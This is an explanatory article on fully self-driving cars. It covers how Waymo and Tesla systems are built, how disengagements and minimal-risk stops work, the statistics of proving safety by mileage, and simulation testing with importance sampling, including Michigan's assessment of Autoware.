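# Fully self-driving cars: testing their dependability, predicting traffic, disengaging and re-planning

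## How driverless cars are built, trained and supervised

A self-driving car uses sensors and a computer to do some or all of a human driver's work. Google began building one in 2009. That project became Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which now sells taxi rides without a human driver in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas. Tesla, which makes electric cars, sells its customers a driving system that they must supervise. Since June 2025 it has also run taxis, some with a person watching the road and some without. Engineers use a scale to distinguish these kinds of systems.

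SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its document J3016. At Level 0 the human does all the sustained driving, perhaps with help from warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed. A Level 2 system does both, while the human watches the road and stays responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 car may still require the person in the driver's seat to take over, whereas a Level 4 car must be able to stop without that person's help. Nobody operates a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere a human could.

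The most important distinction is between Level 2 and below, where a human must supervise the driver assistance, and Level 3 and above, where an automated driving system (ADS) needs no human watching the road. The levels describe who is responsible for the driving, not how well the car drives. A car that can cross a city without a single correction is still Level 2 if its design relies on a human to catch its mistakes. Every ADS below Level 5 also has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, roads, weather and times its makers designed it for. An ODD might include the surface streets of a desert city at any hour, in rain but not in snow.

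### From sensors to steering

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 13 meters a second, about 29 miles an hour, on a street with one lane each way. A cyclist is 25 meters ahead, riding at 5 meters a second, and a van is parked 10 meters beyond her. In two seconds she will reach the van and have to swing out into the lane.

A driverless car senses its surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras pick up color and lettering, such as hazard lights or the words on a road sign. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance from their reflections, which gives a three-dimensional picture even in the dark. Radar measures distance with radio waves. It also measures speed directly and works through rain and fog. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional layout, in which the sensor data then passes through four layers of software.

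Perception turns the raw sensor readings into a list of objects, such as a stationary van and a cyclist, with the cyclist's distance and speed. Motion prediction estimates where each object may be over the next several seconds. The cyclist could do several things, so a useful prediction gives each a probability, say 80% that she swings out around the van, 15% that she brakes behind it and 5% that she mounts the sidewalk. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. It might compare slowing down behind her with pulling wide, which only works if the oncoming lane is empty. Control turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats many times a second with fresh readings.

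Predicting the cyclist's swerve lets the car brake more gently. The car is closing on her at 8 meters a second. To match her speed within the 25-meter gap, it must slow by 8² / (2 × 25), or about 1.3 meters per second each second. If the software reacts only after she swerves, the gap is down to 9 meters and the car must brake firmly, at about 3.6 meters per second each second. Either rate would bring the car right up to her back wheel, so a sensible planner would start braking earlier still. Errors in perception also carry over into prediction. If the perception software mistakes the cyclist for part of the van, the prediction software won't forecast her path.

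### Separate modules, single networks and how they learn

Engineers used to build these stages separately. Waymo's early system had one model for finding pedestrians, another for tracking cars and another for reading traffic lights, an arrangement that Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) dismisses as "modular spaghetti". Separate stages can also lose information, because a programmer has to decide what perception passes to prediction, perhaps an object's type, speed and turn signal. The cyclist's glance over her shoulder may be the best clue to what she will do next, but it gets lost unless the programmer thought to include it.

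An end-to-end model is one trained network that maps sensor data to driving actions or a path. During training, the output error is passed back through the network to adjust every part of it, so the training data determine which details the network keeps. Tesla replaced its modular code with this approach because "codifying human values was really difficult", its AI chief Ashok Elluswamy said in a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. However, a single network is harder for engineers to inspect. In a modular system they can check whether perception found a cyclist, while in a single network they may see only that the car drove too close to her.

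The two designs overlap more than the companies' marketing suggests. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, and that a system can have several modules and still train them together, as Waymo's does. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and the British company Wayve play down the modules in their own systems. This is an informed guess, since the author interviewed Waymo's co-chief executive but had only public talks and interviews to go on for Tesla.

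Either kind of model can learn to drive through imitation learning, which trains it to copy recorded human driving. The model proposes a path past a van, for example, and the training program compares it with the path the human took and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Nobody has to define good driving, but the model has little to guide it once its own small errors put the car in a situation the recordings don't cover.

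Reinforcement learning trains a driving model by trial and error, using a score. The model drives, usually in simulation, and gains points for making progress and loses them for braking hard or squeezing past a cyclist. Over time it shifts toward the behavior that scored well. This process doesn't train the model to account for anything the score leaves out.

### Waymo's design

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of outside microphones, with a view of up to 500 meters (Waymo, 2024). The microphones pick up sirens, often before the cameras can see the emergency vehicle. In February, Waymo (2026) said it was about to begin driverless operation with this hardware on the Ojai, a purpose-built van. It named the Hyundai IONIQ 5 as another platform. By August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026), about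 300 Ojais were carrying passengers alongside the older Jaguar I-Pace, so most of the fleet was still the earlier generation.

The cars also carry high-definition maps, detailed surveys of lanes, curbs and signals. The software uses the map as one more input, which frees computing power for whatever has changed since the survey.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the fullest account of the software. A fast component, the sensor fusion encoder, merges camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned summaries of them. A slower component, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, and the slower component can prompt the car to turn round even if the lane beside the fire is physically clear. Both components feed a third network, the world decoder.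 A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows this decoder producing both the car's own driving actions and the predictions about other road users, so prediction and planning are no longer separate stages as they are in the textbook pipeline.

These models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains large "teacher" versions and then trains smaller "student" versions to reproduce their behavior. A separate onboard validation layer checks each path the student proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Waymo calls this layer independent but also describes it as AI-based in its August post, so "independent" here means only that the layer is separate from the driving model.

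In its early years, Waymo trained mostly on human driving. It now has far more data from its driverless cars. A model named the Critic searches that data for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training examples. Waymo also runs reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator. It adapts one foundation model, a large general network, to serve as the driving model, the simulator and the Critic. This is efficient, but a weakness in the foundation model could carry over to all three, and the simulator and the Critic might then miss the driving model's mistakes.

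Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems using only cameras did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. He may well be right, but neither the interview nor Waymo's own post gives test results for the rejected designs. Axios also noted that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favor the company with the longest record.

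Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). The company does not publish a breakdown by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, compared with little more than 50 each in Houston and Orlando. By these estimates, well over half of the fleet operates in the first three cities, so Waymo's totals mostly reflect driving there.

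Counts of Waymo's markets differ slightly. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported 14 cities in September, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported 13 operating areas in November, five of which had included freeways until Waymo paused freeway service. The areas keep growing. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that Waymo added this territory within about a week in October.

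### Tesla's three products

Tesla relies on cameras. According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, its Cybercab has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, and a neural network uses the video to identify objects, estimate their sizes and work out the car's path. This saves money on every car, but Tesla is betting that better software can make up for fewer kinds of sensor. Tesla has published much less than Waymo about how its network works.

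Tesla uses three names that are easy to confuse. The first, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is Level 2 software for private owners. A footnote to the name in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reads: "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous". *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Tencent article on Tesla's third quarter, reports 1.74 million active subscriptions, up 67% in a year. None of the cars in this fleet, by far Tesla's largest, are driverless.

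Robotaxi is Tesla's ride service. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* lists eight cities in Texas and Florida where it ran in November 2026, mostly with ordinary Model Y cars. It also runs in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a driver supervises from inside the car. Tesla states that those cars use FSD (Supervised), which makes them Level 2. The cars that give unsupervised rides in Austin fit the description of Level 4.

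Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. It entered service in Austin on September 3, 2026 and in Dallas in November, and is due to start in Miami on December 10. Because no occupant could drive it, it has no supervised mode to fall back on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the car meets safety standards.

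It is hard to say how many Cybercabs are in service. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, found 1,107 on the state register in late November, including 285 registered in a single day, but riders had logged only 518. Some registered cars may be sitting in lots, and riders may not have logged every car in service.

Tesla's mileage is also uncertain. In early December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether Tesla's total included supervised miles. The Tencent article gave a figure of about 2 million unsupervised miles at the end of September. Reaching 10 million nine weeks later would require growth of nearly 20% a week. That is possible, since Tesla spoke of double-digit weekly growth, but supervised miles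 could also account for much of the difference.

### Dependability, and the trouble with stopping

Engineers use "dependability" to cover several properties, four of which matter here. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. Reliability is the chance that the car completes a trip without failing. Availability is the share of time it is fit for use. Maintainability is how quickly and surely people can repair it, including whether software fixes last.

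A driverless car can do well on one measure of dependability and badly on another. Imagine a fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day. Each car gets stuck once every 100 hours on average and needs half an hour to get going again. Availability is then 100 / (100 + 0.5), or 99.5%, and the car completes about 99% of one-hour trips without getting stuck. But the fleet drives 40,000 hours a day, so cars still get stuck about 400 times a day across the city.

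When an ADS cannot continue its trip, it performs a minimal risk maneuver, such as pulling over with its hazard lights on. The stopped state that results is called the minimal risk condition. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available at that moment, which may still be high in a tunnel or on a ramp.

A car that stopped whenever it was uncertain would rarely hit anyone, but it would be useless as a taxi. It might not even be safe overall, because a stopped car can shift risk onto other people. Tandon and colleagues collected public accounts of such stops. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly obstructed traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency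 medical vehicle.

None of these three accounts involves a collision, so a count of crashes would miss them all. The collection is also limited. It has eleven entries, including one about a delivery vehicle rather than a passenger car and some about cars that kept driving when they should have stopped. It doesn't count the stops that caused no trouble, so it shows that stopping can do harm but can't be used to estimate how often.

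### Three meanings of disengagement

Strictly, a disengagement happens when automated control ends, whether the system or a person ends it. In practice, people use the word for three different events, and the example of the cyclist and the van can illustrate all three.

A test driver may take over because the car seems to be braking too late for a cyclist. The cause may be a software fault or only the driver's nervousness. If a sensor fails in a car with no driver, the system can pull over and stop by itself. If a van blocks the lane and the only way past crosses a solid line, the car can wait behind the van and send a question to a person in an operations center.

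In remote assistance, a human gives the car advice or a confirmation, for instance that it may cross a line on the road, while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the human steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance. Only remote driving ends automated control, so a company could truthfully report very few disengagements even if its cars needed remote assistance all day.

This street scene raises four questions. How can anyone test such a car thoroughly enough to call it dependable when the failures that matter most are rare? How well can it predict what the cyclist will do? When it cannot cope, how should it disengage, and who or what takes over? After it has stopped behind the van, or the cyclist has done something it did not predict, how does it re-plan and get moving again?

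## What statistical theory says about proving dependability by driving

The most direct way to show that a car is dependable is to drive it a long way and count its failures. A failure can be a death, an injury, a crash or a car stuck in the road, as long as the testers choose the definition before they start. The hard part is working out how far the car must drive.

### The zero-failure formula

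Suppose a car fails at a rate R per mile, and every mile carries the same risk whatever happened on the others. Its chance of getting through one mile is 1 − R. Its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Rn) when R is small. Testers who want 95% confidence choose n so that a car with failure rate R would have only a 5% chance of a clean run that long. For any confidence level C, the distance is

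n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / R

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, or about 3. This gives the "rule of three": after n miles without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Tesla has announced a total of 10 million miles. If a fleet drove that far without a death, the bound would be 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 25 times the American average.

The 95% confidence means that a car with a failure rate of R or worse would probably have failed during the test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this car's failure rate is below R, because that chance also depends on how likely the car was to be that good before the test.

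*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, applied the formula to American roads. It took the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which makes the distance 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which makes it 294 million. Waymo's driverless total, more than 200 million miles, is already of this order. But these distances assume no deaths, and a single death would raise the 275 million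 to about 435 million.

### Why comparisons take billions of miles

Driving without a failure only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. Estimating the rate precisely requires observing many failures, because a count of x rare events typically varies by about √x through chance. To get within 20% of the true fatality rate at 95% confidence, testers would need to observe (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

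Showing a modest improvement is harder still. Suppose driverless cars have a death rate 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, the human rate would produce about 54 deaths and the lower rate about 43. Chance typically moves a count of 43 by six or seven either way, so a gap of 11 is only just statistically significant, and the better fleet would fail the test half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that raising its chance of passing to 80% would take 11 billion miles. The required distance grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

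Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles:

| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
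| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these totals are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. Kalra and Paddock point out that many injuries and crashes go unreported, and that the human death rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Derek Jones, who studies software engineering, objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that 100 cars is a tiny fleet. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A larger fleet would indeed shorten the test. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day at 25 miles an hour, would cover 275 million miles in nine months, although 11 billion would still take 30 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND study was about whether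 to allow mass operation in the first place. A fleet large enough to collect the miles quickly is already in mass operation, and at human drivers' fatality rate one would expect three deaths in 275 million miles and 96 in 8.8 billion. Strigini compares this with aviation, where regulators must judge a new airliner before it has an operating record.

### Independent miles, constant conditions, unchanged software

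A fault in a fleet's shared software, or a storm, can affect many cars at once, as when about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach. When failures cluster, a record without failures is weaker evidence of dependability. If failures came in pairs, there would be half as many separate incidents for the same number of failures, and testers would need 550 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million.

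Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine single decisions by a car's software and consider independence "only approximate, at best" there too. They also point out that a safety monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real hazard, and that a log that lists only "failures" doesn't show which occurred. Assessors who use such a log can end up overconfident even when they try to be conservative. Even with a detailed log, once the car has braked, someone must reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

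Driving conditions also vary between cities. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, analyzed 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, regardless of fault. The crash rate ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. Jang had to estimate each city's recent mileage from its share of Waymo's past total, which probably makes newer markets such as Austin look worse than they are. But San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo had driven much more than in Austin, also had more than twice Phoenix's rate, so a clean record in Phoenix would be weak evidence of safety in either city.

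Software changes are the most awkward problem, because developers keep updating the car while they collect the evidence. Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update, and every change in the car's surroundings, may invalidate earlier experience. If the count of miles had to restart each time, proof by mileage would be impossible. A fleet that covers a million miles a day and gets new software every month collects about 30 million miles per version. Even without a single death, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate.

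Most updates presumably change the risk only a little, but a small code change can greatly alter behavior, and outsiders have almost no way to measure the effect. Jang treats each release as a sudden change in risk but found only three version labels in the public crash reports, and one of them covered about 99% of the crashes.

### What prior evidence buys

Bayesian statisticians ask how much a given number of miles should change an assessor's prior, which is what the assessor had reason to believe before the test. Strigini and Bev Littlewood applied this reasoning to airliners in 1993 and found that, for a claim of less than one accident per billion hours, the flying a manufacturer can do before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence engineers already had. Strigini considers the Bayesian approach more realistic than the RAND calculation because nobody would develop a car without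 precautions that give some confidence in it before it reaches the road.

A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. When a test produces few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) address this with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the car meets an engineering target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable result.

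Of 100 hypothetical car designs, 90 meet a target of one hundredth of the human death rate. The assessor wants to claim that a design is safer than human drivers, so in the worst case the other ten just miss this, with a death rate equal to the human one. Each design drives 69 million miles. A design at the human rate has a 47% chance of finishing without a death, so about 4.7 of the ten do. About 89.3 of the 90 good designs also finish without one. Of the 94 designs with clean records, 95% are good. The assessor therefore needs only a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles to claim at 95% confidence that a design with a clean record is safer than human drivers.

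In symbols, with prior confidence θ, target rate ε and claimed rate p, the distance without a death is

n ≈ ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

At θ = 50% this gives 273 million miles, almost the same as the RAND figure. At θ = 10% it gives 476 million.

The assessor needs fewer miles because of the prior, and the driving itself rules out only about half of the bad designs. If the prior is wrong and only 10 of the 100 designs meet the target, about 10 good designs and 42 bad ones will remain after the same 69 million clean miles. The assessor would then report 95% confidence when the correct figure is 19%.

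The argument therefore depends on what justifies the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest backup safety systems that don't use machine learning and are simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. That would be harder to argue for Waymo, which describes its onboard validation layer as AI-based. Simulation could supply some of the confidence, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that simply accumulating miles is impractical even in simulation, unless testers make dangerous events more frequent.

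A death during testing also greatly increases the number of miles this method requires. To claim a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues need 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely. In the worst case, the good designs have the lowest death rate the assessor considers physically possible, here one in 10¹⁵ miles. A death is so unlikely at that rate that it counts heavily against the car being one of the good designs. The number of extra miles therefore depends on this lowest rate, which nobody can measure directly.

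### How much old mileage carries over

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a car that moves to a new city or receives new software. The assessor also states how confident they are that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old one. If the car has already driven the 69 million clean miles, it needs no new ones when the assessor is certain, about 19 million more at 99% confidence, and about 170 million more at 80%.

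The 170 million miles is more than the 69 million the car would need if the assessor discarded the old record and started again. But starting again assumes 90% confidence that the car meets its target in the new city, whereas here the assessor claims only that the new city is probably no worse. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in the old city increase the distance required in the new one. The worst case that fits the assessor's doubt is a car that is nearly perfect in the old city and unsafe in the new one, and a longer clean record makes it more believable that the car is nearly perfect in the old city.

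Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticize the common practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. In their example, the same car drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. Hazardous scenarios fall from 14% of all scenarios to 9%, and on this basis they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario per 1,000 from 84.4% to 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

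Partial reuse seems more reasonable than full reuse or none, but the exchange rate is only as reliable as the 90% figure, and deriving that figure from "14% against 9%" takes judgment. The example also keeps the software fixed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, but updates may matter more than the seasons for a fleet that changes its software often.

Insurers face the same question when they set a price for a new city. Jang uses a standard insurance method that blends each city's own crash rate with the average across cities, giving the city's own rate more weight when it has more data. Phoenix's own record gets a weight of 0.46, so its rate of 2.9 crashes per million miles and the four-city average of 5.6 combine to give about 4.4. Austin's record gets a weight of only 0.12. For a city with no record, Jang relies most on data from cities with similar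 streets and traffic. The resulting 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range.

Jang's central estimates for new cities, between 0.7 and 1.2, are hard to believe because all four existing cities had much higher rates. The formula for new cities appears to omit the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by about six for the version involved in nearly all the crashes. Correcting this would raise the estimates, but the intervals would still be wide.

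A company can also limit the harm its cars might do while it has little evidence that they are safe. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small deployment and uses its safe operation to justify a larger one for a limited period. Each stage has to provide only enough confidence for the driving planned in the next, so the company doesn't have to prove a lifetime death rate before deploying its first car.

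## Tests in simulation and on closed tracks

Companies can stage dangerous situations in a computer simulation or on a closed track before a car carries passengers. Nobody gets hurt, and engineers can repeat the same near-collision after every software update. A statistical proof of safety requires billions of miles of driving. Simulating those miles would cost less than driving them, but simulated miles may not be an adequate substitute for real ones.

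### The curse of rarity

If simulated traffic behaves like real traffic, danger is as rare in the simulation as on the road. Drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles. A realistic simulation of a car that drives as well as they do would cover more than 300,000 miles for every crash, so the computer would spend almost all its time on uneventful miles that reveal nothing about safety.

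Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous events is compounded by the huge number of combinations of weather, road layout and behavior that can produce them. The problem affects training as well as testing. A neural network learns by averaging small corrections over many examples, and if only one example in a million contains a hazard, random variation in the rest obscures the useful correction. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that making hazards ten times rarer increases the variance of this average about tenfold. The problem also gets worse as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer failures to learn from.

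### Making hazards common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling is a way for testers to avoid most of the empty miles. They estimate from recorded driving how often each hazard occurs naturally, then run the simulation with those hazards much more frequent. Afterwards they multiply each crash by a weight, which is the natural probability of the events in that run divided by their probability in the test:

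crash rate ≈ (1/n) × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ), where w = P(x) / q(x)

Here n is the number of runs, and c is 1 if a run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the natural probability of the sequence of events x, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of the car on one pass in 100,000, and the car hits her in one swerve out of ten. The true rate is one crash per million passes, so testers would need about 50 million ordinary passes to see 50 crashes. If they instead make her swerve on about half of 1,000 passes, the car hits her about 50 times. Each crash is then weighted by the real swerve rate divided by the test rate, which is 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in a million.

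This works only if the testers make the right events frequent. Suppose a software fault also makes the car hit her once in a million passes when she rides straight on. The true rate is now about two crashes per million. But the test has only 500 passes without a swerve, so its chance of including such a crash is one in 2,000. The testers would nearly always report one crash per million, half the true rate. If the test did include such a crash, that crash would have a weight of about 2 and the estimate would jump to about 2,000 per million. Statisticians call the method "unbiased" because the average over many such tests would be correct, but any single test could be badly wrong.

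Long trips make the weights harder to control. A run's weight is the product of one ratio for every action by every simulated road user, so if the testers alter hundreds of actions, a few runs can outweigh all the others. In an earlier version of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For this reason, most earlier tests of this kind covered only short scenes with a few vehicles.

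Researchers applied these ideas to driverless cars well before the recent Michigan work. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that nobody can verify that a car is "correct", since running a red light may be the right way to escape an out-of-control truck. It proposes estimating a probability instead, such as the chance that the time left before a collision falls below a safe minimum.

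### Training the traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, extended importance sampling to longer and busier drives by training a neural network to control the simulated traffic around the car. The network lets most vehicles behave naturally and selects which one does something dangerous, and when. Because it alters few actions, most of the ratios in each weight stay at 1.

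Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train this network, because nearly all the data came from moments when no crash was possible. Feng and colleagues deleted those moments and joined up the rest, which is why their method is called "dense". In one experiment, they deleted 99.3% of the time steps. The ordinary method never made progress, while the dense one learned to make the car crash more often. The network also had to help estimate the crash rate, so its score penalized it for crashes with large weights, which make the estimate unstable.

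The main experiment used a 400-meter stretch of simulated two-lane highway. Estimating the car's crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. In the trained traffic, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. Applying the weights to these results gave the natural rate of about 1.6 crashes per 10 million runs. For 25-kilometer trips, the reduction was smaller, about 940-fold.

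Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two closed tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with a calculated figure of more than 20 million on each without the method, a speed-up of more than 100,000-fold. All these ratios leave out the computing time for training the traffic. The simulation experiments show convincingly that the method gives the same answer as a much longer simulation, but they don't show that the longer simulation matches what happens on the road.

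### Michigan's two tests

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a two-part safety assessment that an outside body could run without access to a car's software. They tried it on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For that skill, the researchers took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and calculated how hard a car would have to brake in each. A case counted as high-risk if it required harder braking than 99% of the human drivers managed. The researchers left out trivial cases and unavoidable crashes, then ran each remaining case three times. The car failed the skill if it collided in any run.

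Autoware passed 6 of the 14, as Liu and colleagues report in the second part. It handled cut-ins, following another car, a vehicle drifting into its lane from alongside, pedestrians at crosswalks, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights. It failed the other eight by very different margins:

| Skill failed | Test cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
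| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turning left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

The test deliberately contains many hard cases, so these percentages aren't crash rates for ordinary driving. Passing also didn't always mean driving well. Autoware reacted too cautiously to 81% of cut-ins, and needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash.

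A pass is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Liu and colleagues certify each skill at 95% confidence. Their calculation assumes that a car that passes one case has zero chance of failing any sufficiently similar case, but their other test found such a failure.

That second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the car in continuous traffic and estimates a crash rate by importance sampling. At each moment, the simulator multiplies the natural probability of each possible maneuver by the chance that it would cause a crash, then adds up the results for each vehicle. It makes dangerous maneuvers more likely for the vehicle with the highest total. The formula comes from a method that members of the group published in 2021, so this test doesn't depend on the trained network from the 2023 study. The test uses a model of human driving to judge which maneuvers are dangerous, so it may concentrate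 on situations that are hard for people and undersample those that are hard only for a particular piece of software.

To make crashes happen for realistic reasons, the researchers gave simulated drivers a small chance of failing to notice a nearby vehicle. They adjusted these lapses until the mix of simulated crashes resembled that of real crashes. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

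Autoware drove about 3,500 laps and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed three specific faults:

- When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware re-planned its path, hit a software error and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.
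- When Autoware had the right of way, it didn't slow for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path.
- Its prediction software ignored traffic lights. It stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car that was facing a red light, because it expected the car to keep going.

### What the Michigan results imply for commercial fleets

The crash rate applies to Autoware, not to Waymo or Tesla. At 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would have produced about 600,000 crashes. Jang counted 648 in just under a year. Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not match commercial systems and that they chose it because it is available to researchers.

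The researchers also bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the exact position of every object, an advantage no commercial car has on the road. All its crashes were therefore failures of prediction, planning or control, and it would probably have done worse if it had relied on its own sensors.

The assessment shows that an outsider can identify a bad driving system and find faults its developers missed, but not yet that the method can tell a good system from a slightly better one. A car that is 1,000 times worse than a human driver will look bad even in a crude simulation, but a difference of 20% could easily come from an error in the simulated traffic.

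The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 on the real track, with version 12.5.5 of the supervised Full Self-Driving software. They mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a car can safely drive over. The Tesla passed five cases with a car turning left and five with a child crossing away from a crosswalk. Autoware had failed at both skills in simulation. The Tesla test was a demonstration at about 20 miles an hour. If the ten cases were a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

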